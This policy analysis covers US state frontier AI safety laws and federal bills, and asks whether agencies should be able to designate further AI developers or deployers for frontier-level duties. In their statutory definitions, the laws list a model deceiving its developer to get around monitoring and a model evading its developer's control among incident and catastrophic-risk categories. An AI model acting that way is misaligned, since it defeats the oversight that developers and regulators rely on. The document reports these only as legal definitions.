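# Designating AI developers and deployers for frontier-level obligations by rulemaking

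## Who has frontier-level obligations now, and who does not

Frontier AI laws are statutes that place safety duties on the companies training the largest general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois each have one. Under all three, a company takes on some duties if it uses enough computing power to train a model, and many more if it also has enough revenue. A company below the computing threshold has none of these duties, however capable its model is and however many people its use of AI affects. Designation by rulemaking is one way to cover such a company. The legislature lets an agency issue a rule extending the duties to another class of companies if the agency finds that class about as risky as the companies the statute already covers.

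Frontier-level obligations currently come almost entirely from state law. Without a federal approach to follow, states have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would borrow many of the states' provisions and restrict state laws on AI model development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the draft's prospects as uncertain.

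### Models, developers and deployers

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts step by step as it works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes. A foundation model, as all three states define it, is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Frontier models are the most advanced foundation models. Lawmakers measure them by compute because, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), progress in AI comes mostly from spending more resources on training, so the leading models at any moment are generally the ones that took the most compute.

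Developers can get a strong model with less compute through fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a task through a further, usually much smaller, round of training. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can pass on a good part of the stronger model's ability for a fraction of the compute.

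A developer trains or modifies a model, and a deployer puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the underlying model. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer. The frontier laws use "deploy" more narrowly, to mean making a frontier model available to a third party, so the bank is not deploying anything under those laws.

### Two tiers of frontier developer

The base text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or has begun to, so the duties can start before the model is finished. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar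 year. A small frontier developer can therefore qualify as large because of its affiliates' revenue.

New York and Illinois use the same two numbers, though New York did not at first. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that it be amended, and the amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the state into line with California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats California's definitions almost word for word. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives New York a test of $100 million in compute costs and a 100-person threshold for catastrophic harm, neither of which is in the amended text.

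Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including a loss of control of a frontier model that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models. In California and Illinois, it also must not silence or punish employees who work on such risks and report a danger.

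Large frontier developers have the heavier load. The centre of it is a frontier AI framework, a published document on how the company manages catastrophic risk. California lists ten topics for it, among them:

- the thresholds the company uses to decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, and the mitigations that follow;
- the use of outside evaluators;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
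- the risks of using a model inside the company before or without release.

The company must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

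The company writes its own framework, and the law penalises it for not following that framework but sets no safety standard. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey compares the three laws. He thinks lawmakers were right to begin with compulsory disclosure, because detailed rules could not keep up with the technology.

The states differ mainly in timing, deadlines and outside checks.

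| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
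| Large developers must register and share the state's costs | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed yearly |
| Outside audit of large developers | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In December 2026, only California's duties bind anyone. Governor Newsom signed that law on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026.

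Illinois added the audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying payment to the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must describe whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. California's bill once required audits too, starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists removing them among the changes that met opponents' concerns, along with raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold.

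In all three statutes, the civil penalties for missing reports and false statements apply only to large frontier developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must publish a transparency report, but it does not face those penalties if it fails to do so. California's whistleblower provisions, however, bind every frontier developer, and an employee can sue under them. "Frontier-level obligations" in any strong sense are therefore the obligations of the large tier, and a rule that designates new companies would have to state which tier they join.

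### What counts as catastrophic risk

Nearly all of these duties hang on one defined term. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from what a frontier developer does with a frontier model: developing, storing, using or deploying it. The risk is that this will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of these things:

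- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not cover a model's output if people could find much the same information publicly without using a foundation model. It also leaves out anything the federal government does lawfully, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A separate section provides that a fall in the value of equity is not property damage, so a stock-market crash does not count on that basis. New York has the same wording, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*.

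The definition of "catastrophic risk" has two consequences for designation. First, it excludes harm that builds up across many small decisions. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects hundreds of thousands of people over a year, there is no single incident, there may be no deaths or injuries, and screening is not on the list of conduct. Second, it covers only risks from a frontier developer's frontier model, so a smaller model that gave a bomb-maker the same help would not pose a catastrophic risk under the statute. An agency that wanted to compare other firms with frontier developers would have to remove the words "frontier developer" and "frontier model" from the definition before applying it.

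The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of frontier AI burdens relatively benign models. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also found that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Although the law is now in force, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the design choices California faces in implementing it.

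### The other tradition: regulating the use

A second body of law regulates AI systems according to the decisions they help make. Lawyers often call it "high-risk" law, after the term in the European Union's AI Act and in Colorado's first AI statute. It covers systems that affect someone's job, loan or home, whatever the model's size, and places duties on deployers as well as developers. The case for this approach is that much of the risk lies with those who use AI. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that frontier developers cannot and should not be expected to do it alone.

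Colorado is the main US example. The state passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in 2024. xAI, an AI developer, sued over it in April 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). On May 14, 2026, the state repealed and replaced the act, according to *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (LawFuel, 2026). The old act never went into operation. Its replacement, SB 26-189, is narrower and starts on January 1, 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). As of early December 2026, Colorado's duties, too, are still a few weeks away.

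The new act covers automated decision-making technology, meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes the act's requirements. The act applies to "consequential decisions" in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Developers must give deployers information on intended uses, known limits, categories of training data and appropriate use. Deployers must keep records and notify people before using the technology on them. If the outcome is bad for the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision in plain language, describe the technology's role, and tell the person how to ask for meaningful human review. People can also have errors in their personal data corrected.

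The state attorney general enforces the act, which gives private parties no right to sue. Until January 1, 2030, a company has 60 days to fix a violation unless it was intentional or repeated. If a system leads to discrimination, the developer and deployer share liability under state anti-discrimination law in proportion to their fault, but the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended.

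A deployer under Colorado's law owes most of its duties to the individual applicant or borrower, one decision at a time, whereas a large frontier developer owes its duties to the public and the state, and they concern the model as a whole.

### Three firms

Three invented firms show what falls between these laws.

Firm A has distilled a strong model using 3×10^25 operations and earns $80 million a year. Its compute is 30 percent of the threshold, so it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under any of the three frontier laws. The statutory count does not mention the compute used to train the stronger "teacher" model, and California's test is how much computing power the person itself used. Firm A would still have no duties under these laws if its model were as good as a frontier model at planning a cyberattack, and no accident with that model could be a "critical safety incident",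 since that term also applies only to frontier models. Firm A would enter the lower tier if it more than tripled its compute, and the upper tier if its revenue also grew to more than six times its present level. Colorado's act would apply to it only as a developer of technology for consequential decisions.

Firm B trains no models but screens 30 million job applicants a year with a frontier model under licence. It cannot be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, because the revenue test applies only to those who have trained a frontier model. Its supplier may well be a large frontier developer with a published framework, but that framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and need not mention hiring. Colorado's act covers Firm B as a deployer in employment, so from January it owes applicants there notice, explanations and human review. California's new regulations on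 automated decisions start on the same day and may also apply, if Firm B is a business that the state's privacy law covers. Ordinary discrimination law applies throughout. Firm B has no duty to publish a risk framework, report incidents to the state or submit to an audit. An error that rejected one applicant in a hundred would affect 300,000 people a year.

Some of the frontier duties would fit Firm B badly, though. It has no unreleased weights to secure, and applicants would learn little from a document about catastrophic risk. Designating it would be useful only if the duties were rewritten to address the risk that justified the designation.

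Firm C fine-tunes an open-weight model, uses the result in its own lending and sells it to 400 banks. Under Colorado's act, it is a deployer when it makes its own lending decisions and a developer when it supplies the banks, which are also deployers. If the original training run and the fine-tuning together took no more than 10^26 operations, the frontier laws do not apply. If the original run alone exceeded that threshold, Firm C's version is also a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But Firm C is probably not a frontier developer, because California and New York both require that the person has used, or intends to use, that much compute, and Firm C used only the small amount needed for fine-tuning. Illinois's engrossed bill has a looser definition, covering a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which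 leaves slightly more room to argue that Firm C is covered. On the natural reading, 400 banks could be running a modified frontier model for which nobody owes a transparency report.

### Statutes and agency rules

Everything above rests on statutes, which a legislature passes and a governor or president normally signs. An agency rule is law that an executive agency writes under a power granted by statute. In the usual US procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed text, takes public comments and issues a final rule with its reasons. The final rule binds companies much as a statute does, but a court can strike it down if it exceeds the agency's power or if the agency has not justified it.

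In Colorado, the statute sets the test for coverage and the attorney general's rules define it further. The act applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output has more than a trivial effect on the result, for instance by ranking or scoring people. In August 2026 the attorney general's office published draft rules with a low-bar and a high-bar version of this test, as 葉 reports. The choice between them affects how many firms the act covers. The office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that several provisions went beyond the statutory text. This is a standard objection to rules, and it is serious when a rule decides who has duties at all.

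Designation would give an agency a larger choice of the same kind. The following model clause, written for this analysis and not taken from any statute, is a plain version of the power:

> "The agency may by rule designate a class of developers or deployers if it finds, on substantial evidence, that the class presents a risk to public safety, civil rights or the economy comparable to that presented by frontier developers."

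Firm A is a candidate under the words "public safety", Firm B under "civil rights", and Firm C under "civil rights" or "the economy". The California Legislature foresaw at least a case like Firm A's, but said that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It had already removed a provision from the bill that would have let the attorney general adjust coverage by regulation.

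## Legal powers to change who is covered

Several laws and bills give a regulator some say over which companies frontier AI rules cover. Some let an official only advise the legislature. Others let the official add duties for companies already covered, or raise the thresholds so that fewer companies meet them. A few would let an official bring in a company that the statute leaves out, though none of those goes as far as the model clause.

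### California: from rulemaking to advice

The rulemaking power that California cut from SB 53 originated in SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models with power to update by regulation which models the law covered. The July 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints much of Newsom's veto message, in which he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models and wrote that "[s]maller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous." Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which said in its June 2025 report that policymakers should have ways to update the numbers in a threshold and to replace the metric altogether.

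The July 2025 version of SB 53 followed that advice. Until the end of 2026, a "large developer" would have been anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General's regulation would have supplied the definition, and the compute test would have survived only until there was such a regulation. The Attorney General could have replaced compute with a test based on model capabilities or on money. In writing the rule, the Attorney General had to take account of:

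- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a company could tell, before training or deploying a model, that the rule would apply to it;
- how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could check the answer.

Even this version would not have let the Attorney General designate Firm A, the invented company that distilled a strong model and earns $80 million a year. The Attorney General could have changed the test for identifying leading companies, but the regulation had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General determined that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a prompt report to the Legislature with a proposal for managing that risk. The Attorney General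 could not include those developers until the Legislature passed another law. Firm A would almost certainly have counted as one of the poorer developers, since the committee's amendments that month added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller startups.

By September the bill had lost even this power to change its coverage by rule. The later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Instead, the California Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year and recommend any changes it thinks the law needs in its definitions of a frontier model and of the two tiers of developer. Its first report to the Legislature is due by January 1, 2027. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models and called adaptability critical, but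 the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models and lets nobody change its coverage by rule.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress recommended changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years. The recommendations had to be based on what models could do to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. An official report of this kind does not change any company's duties, but it puts evidence on the record that a legislature or a later agency can use.

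### New York: more duties for the same companies

Section 1429 of New York's RAISE Act lets an agency use rulemaking to increase what companies must do. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would help safety and transparency and fit the act's purpose. The examples include information after a critical safety incident and a requirement that developers send the office their frontier AI frameworks.

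Neither power extends to the definitions. The office could probably use an implementing rule to settle an unclear question about how to count operations, such as whether a developer must include those it used to generate synthetic training data. Such a rule might put a company just under 10^26 operations over the threshold. It would not cover Firm A, which is at 30 percent of the threshold, because New York counts only the computing power that the developer itself used or intends to use.

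The office may recommend changes to the act in a yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders, starting in 2028. Its power to "designate" by regulation applies to federal incident-reporting rules, not to developers. If the office designates a federal rule that is at least as strict as New York's, a developer can comply with that rule instead.

### The FRONTIER Act: thresholds that only go up

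The most detailed clause in Congress on changing coverage is in the *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with Representative Lori Trahan on July 23, 2026. The bill copies the states' compute threshold and their definition of catastrophic risk almost exactly, but its upper tiers depend mainly on spending.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
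|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (more than 10^26 operations) | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier |

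A company in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below, and its affiliates' money counts toward the thresholds. Because of the spending test, the bill's large tier includes a type of company that the state laws put in their lower tier. For example, a laboratory that trains a frontier model, takes in $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year of investors' money would be a large frontier developer under this bill. In California, its revenue would be far below the $500 million a year that the large tier requires.

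Section 3(f) lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by notice-and-comment rulemaking, and gives no power to lower them. Yet each threshold must be at the level most likely to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to exclude those whose activities do not. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, changes in the cost of training, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds and publish a decision on whether to raise them.

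The power can serve only the second half of that criterion. Suppose the Under Secretary learns that companies can now distil a dangerous model with 3×10^25 operations, as Firm A did. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed, which the bill treats as a relevant factor, and the first half of the criterion calls for a lower threshold. But the Under Secretary can at most decline to raise the threshold above 10^26, and cannot use the power to cover those companies.

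The bill's definition of catastrophic risk, like the states', covers only a frontier developer's frontier models. Under a literal reading, no company below the compute threshold presents catastrophic risk, so a review could never find that the law leaves out a risky developer. The other half of the provision would not work either, because any company removed by raising the threshold would by definition stop presenting catastrophic risk. A court would probably look for a more sensible reading, but the drafters could avoid the problem by defining the risk without mentioning who creates it.

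The one-way power addresses a real problem, which is that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, including some with ordinary products. The California committee's July analysis cites a projection that, compared with 2023, some models would take about 100 times the training resources in 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030. If so, training runs of 10^26 operations will soon be common. The FRONTIER Act's supporters wanted to keep the law to a few companies. In a statement released by Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill for covering only the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models and for tying coverage to large investments. Lori Trahan's office calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow" in its *Section-by-Section Summary*.

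The bill's emergency power has the same limit. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it is a frontier developer's frontier model, so the power would not cover Firm A.

### A definition that Congress must approve

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, every developer whose systems pass a compute threshold would have to take part before deploying them, and violators would face steep daily fines. The Secretary of Energy's power to change which systems are covered would fall between advice and rulemaking. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only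 if Congress approved it.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Secretary more influence than California's Department of Technology has. The Secretary would send Congress a finished definition, which could be wider than the old one, and Congress would have to vote on it only once. Approval would still amount to passing a law, however. Most federal rules take effect unless Congress votes to stop them, but under this bill the old definition would stay in place if Congress deadlocked. Requiring approval would avoid most of the constitutional doubts about letting an agency decide who has duties, because the elected legislature would make that choice itself.

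The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan could recommend an entirely different approach to coverage, though that change would also need legislation.

### Bills that could add companies

Two House bills from 2026 would let an agency regulate companies that the statute does not already cover. Each contains only part of the model clause.

The first is H.R. 8094, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*. It would cover anyone who "provides use of or services from" a foundation model, if the model meets any one of four tests:

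- it is very good, or would be after an easy modification, at tasks that could seriously endanger civil rights, consumers, public health or safety, the national economy or security in general;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users, including those who reach it through another company;
- people download it more than 10 million times a month;
- it took more than 10^26 operations to train.

The risk test in H.R. 8094 names all three of the model clause's subjects but works quite differently. Under the model clause, companies have duties only after an agency makes a finding about their class. H.R. 8094 applies its test directly to each AI model, and a company has to work out for itself whether its model poses a "significant risk". At least 14 days before taking action, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce the act, would have to tell a company that the act covers it.

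Firm A would probably come under this bill without being designated if its model is as good as a frontier model at planning cyberattacks. Firm B trains no models, but if it sells its screening service to employers, it provides services from a frontier model, and the bill does not require it to have trained that model. Firm C, which fine-tunes an open-weight model for lending, would have to decide whether the model's skill at credit decisions poses a significant risk to civil rights. The bill exempts a "fully open-source" model but does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether the exemption would cover Firm C's fine-tuned version.

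The duties are much lighter than those of a large frontier developer. The FTC would write rules on what companies must disclose about training data, testing, limitations and performance. A company whose covered model is built on another covered model, even through a software connection, would only need to link to the original's disclosures and describe significant changes. Firm B might comply with the act by providing little more than the link.

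H.R. 8094 also lets the FTC "update" the numbers of users and downloads and the quantity of compute by regulation "as the Commission considers appropriate". Unlike "increase" in the FRONTIER Act, "update" allows a change in either direction. The FTC could bring in Firm A by cutting the compute figure to 10^25, regardless of what its model could do and without finding that Firm A was dangerous. The FTC could not alter the risk test in the same way. The updating clause refers to a "number of monthly output instances" in that test, but the test contains no such number. The reference looks like a remnant of an earlier draft.

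The second bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would let the Commerce Department determine which AI models the reporting rules cover, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, and the department would have to pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also use rulemaking to require developers to report any other "capability, incident, or combination of circumstances" relating to serious harm to national security or public safety.

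This comes closer than anything else in the bills to letting an agency choose which companies are covered. It is still much narrower than the model clause. It covers only developers, so it excludes Firm B, and the harms it names do not include discrimination or economic damage. It also imposes only one main duty, which is to report. A legislature can more easily accept giving an agency a wide choice of companies when those companies only have to file a report rather than undergo a yearly audit.

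The Senate talks of autumn 2026 produced no public text. Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (the senior Democrat involved) led the talks. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would have required developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of certain models. Reuters adds in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

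The bill was to apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", which at the time meant models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If that had become the statutory test, someone would have had to decide which models met it, and decide again with every new release. A test based on capability can give an agency much of the power to designate, even if the statute never mentions designation. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

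### Where the bills stand

Other members of Congress have since gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills as of December 4: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the department's AI testing centre require them to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

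These are large powers over what a covered company may do. Legislators have been far less willing to delegate the separate power to decide which companies the law covers. Even the July text of the FRONTIER Act, with its one-way thresholds, directs the Under Secretary to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year.

| Measure | Who acts | What they may change | Status in early December 2026 |
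|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Department of Technology | Nothing directly; recommends new definitions | In force; first report due by January 1, 2027 |
| RAISE Act, section 1429, New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Reporting and publication duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, section 3(f), July text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Thresholds, upwards only | Not enacted; Trahan has a revised bill, without Obernolte formally on it |
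| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Secretary of Energy | Definition, if Congress approves | Not enacted |
| H.R. 8094 | FTC | User, download and compute numbers, either way | Not enacted; introduced March 26 and sent to House Energy and Commerce |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | Models covered and incidents to report | Not enacted |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Not settled | Not settled | Stalled in September |
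| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Approves or refuses releases | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in Commerce | Sets safety standards, blocks releases | Discussion draft |

The original FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce in September. The SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan bill of the three that Hashim and colleagues count. Its sponsors announced it on November 19 in a release from Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Any federal bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again.

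### The model clause, phrase by phrase

Compared with these provisions, the model clause is short and leaves a good deal open. Here it is again:

> "The agency may by rule designate a class of developers or deployers if it finds, on substantial evidence, that the class presents a risk to public safety, civil rights or the economy comparable to that presented by frontier developers."

A real statute would have to name the agency that decides who is covered, and the choice affects which risks that agency can judge well. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, so it would understand the risks of Firm C's lending better than those of biological weapons. The Commerce Department has AI testers but little experience of discrimination cases. The FTC has experience in consumer protection. No agency in the table above is an obvious expert on all three of the clause's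 subjects.

The agency must act "by rule", so it has to go through notice and comment and cannot designate Firm A by letter. The word "may" leaves it free to do nothing. The clause has no equivalent of California's yearly review or the FRONTIER Act's review every two years. It also has no procedure for releasing a class that has become less risky, although an agency that can adopt a rule can ordinarily repeal it.

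The agency could define a "class" by any feature that companies share, such as compute, training method, industry or the number of people affected. H.R. 8094, by contrast, lets the FTC change only three numbers. The model clause also needs its own definition of "deployers". If a legislature added the clause to SB 53 without changing that law's narrow definition of "deploy", Firm B might not be a deployer, because it uses its supplier's model and does not pass it on.

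The agency must find, on substantial evidence, a risk "comparable to that presented by frontier developers". This is a stricter condition than the FTC's freedom to update numbers as it "considers appropriate". But the comparison has no fixed baseline, because frontier developers range from a company with one ageing model trained with just over 10^26 operations to the largest laboratories. The clause also does not specify whether to measure their risk before or after accounting for their safeguards. If the agency measures it after, every improvement in frontier developers' safeguards lowers the level of risk at which the agency can designate others.

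The clause does not specify which duties a designated class would have. The agency might conclude that the class has all the duties of a large frontier developer, only those of a smaller one, or whichever duties the agency selects. Under New York's section 1429, by contrast, the office can write new duties but cannot add companies. To impose suitable duties on Firm B, whose hiring tool has little to do with weapons or stolen model weights, a legislature would need to grant both powers together.

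### How open should the power be?

People who want an open rulemaking power argue mainly that the technology changes faster than statutes. The California committee made this argument for the Attorney General's power in July 2025. As training becomes more efficient, a developer may need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, and compute may stop being a good indicator of how dangerous a model is. Without a rulemaking power, every correction requires a new law. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due 15 months after Newsom signed SB 53, and any bill to carry them out would come later.

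Agencies can be slow too. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after the final rule, which would follow months of drafting and comment. Hashim and colleagues call delay the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. State legislatures, however, passed three frontier laws in under a year. The argument that agencies act faster than legislatures is therefore more persuasive for Congress, where the Senate talks stalled without a published bill, than for California or New York.

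Opponents reply that companies need to know whether the rules will cover them. A developer can estimate its training compute before training begins, but it cannot predict whether an agency will find its class "comparable" to the frontier. California's July bill tried to address this by directing the Attorney General to favour tests that companies could apply early and outsiders could verify. The same instruction would work in a designation clause. A rule covering "developers that distil a model using more than 10^25 operations" would be as easy to apply as the present statute. But until the agency acts, investors in a company like Firm A would still not know whether a rule is coming. A long notice period would make that uncertainty less harmful but would not remove it.

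Mission creep is a better objection to the model clause as written. A legislature might create the power with biological weapons in mind and then find the agency regulating recruitment software. H.R. 8094 shows how a broad list of risks leads to a broad list of duties. It requires disclosures about biological weapons, critical infrastructure, elections, housing loans, education and hiring. The model clause's reference to "the economy" is wider still, since almost any large business presents some risk to the economy. The usual answer is to list the harms covered and limit the duties to them. An agency could still designate Firm A, because the legislature has already decided that help with weapons and cyberattacks is dangerous, and only the compute test leaves Firm A out. The case for covering Firm B by rule is weaker, because no frontier law treats discrimination in hiring as a frontier risk.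 The agency would be adding a new purpose to the law as well as a new company.

Rulemaking also risks capture, in which the regulated industry comes to control its regulator. Large developers could press an agency to designate smaller rivals, who would find the paperwork harder to afford, or to leave their own affiliates and customers alone. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to consult AI developers, among others, when it sets the bill's reporting thresholds. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted" to set the rules that protect public safety, and asked for binding government standards.

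Lobbyists can still influence the decision when the legislature keeps it, as the fate of the Attorney General's power in SB 53 shows. An agency, unlike a legislature, has to publish its reasons and defend them in court. Which way the power can move a threshold may matter more than who holds it. Under section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, a company just above a threshold could ask the Under Secretary to raise it, but someone worried about a company just below it could not ask for it to be lowered.

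## How far a legislature can leave the choice to an agency

A company that an agency designates is likely to argue that only the legislature could have put it under the law. The agency's defence would run like this:

1. A legislature may let an agency decide who has duties under a statute, as long as it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.
2. "A risk comparable to that presented by frontier developers" is an intelligible principle.
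3. The agency's rule stays within that principle.
4. The designation is therefore lawful.

Federal courts almost always allow Congress to delegate on these terms. Whether "comparable" gives enough guidance, and whether a particular rule stays within that guidance, depends heavily on which harm the agency has in mind. State courts apply their states' constitutions, and New York's courts are wary of agencies that make new policy under general powers.

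### Congress may delegate the choice

Article I of the US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot pass that power on, but it can leave an agency some discretion in carrying out a statute. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed such discretion if the statute contains an intelligible principle to guide it. Only two delegations have failed this test, both in 1935. One let the President ban certain shipments of oil, with no criterion for when to do so. The other let him approve codes of conduct for whole industries, guided by little more than a general aim of reviving the economy.

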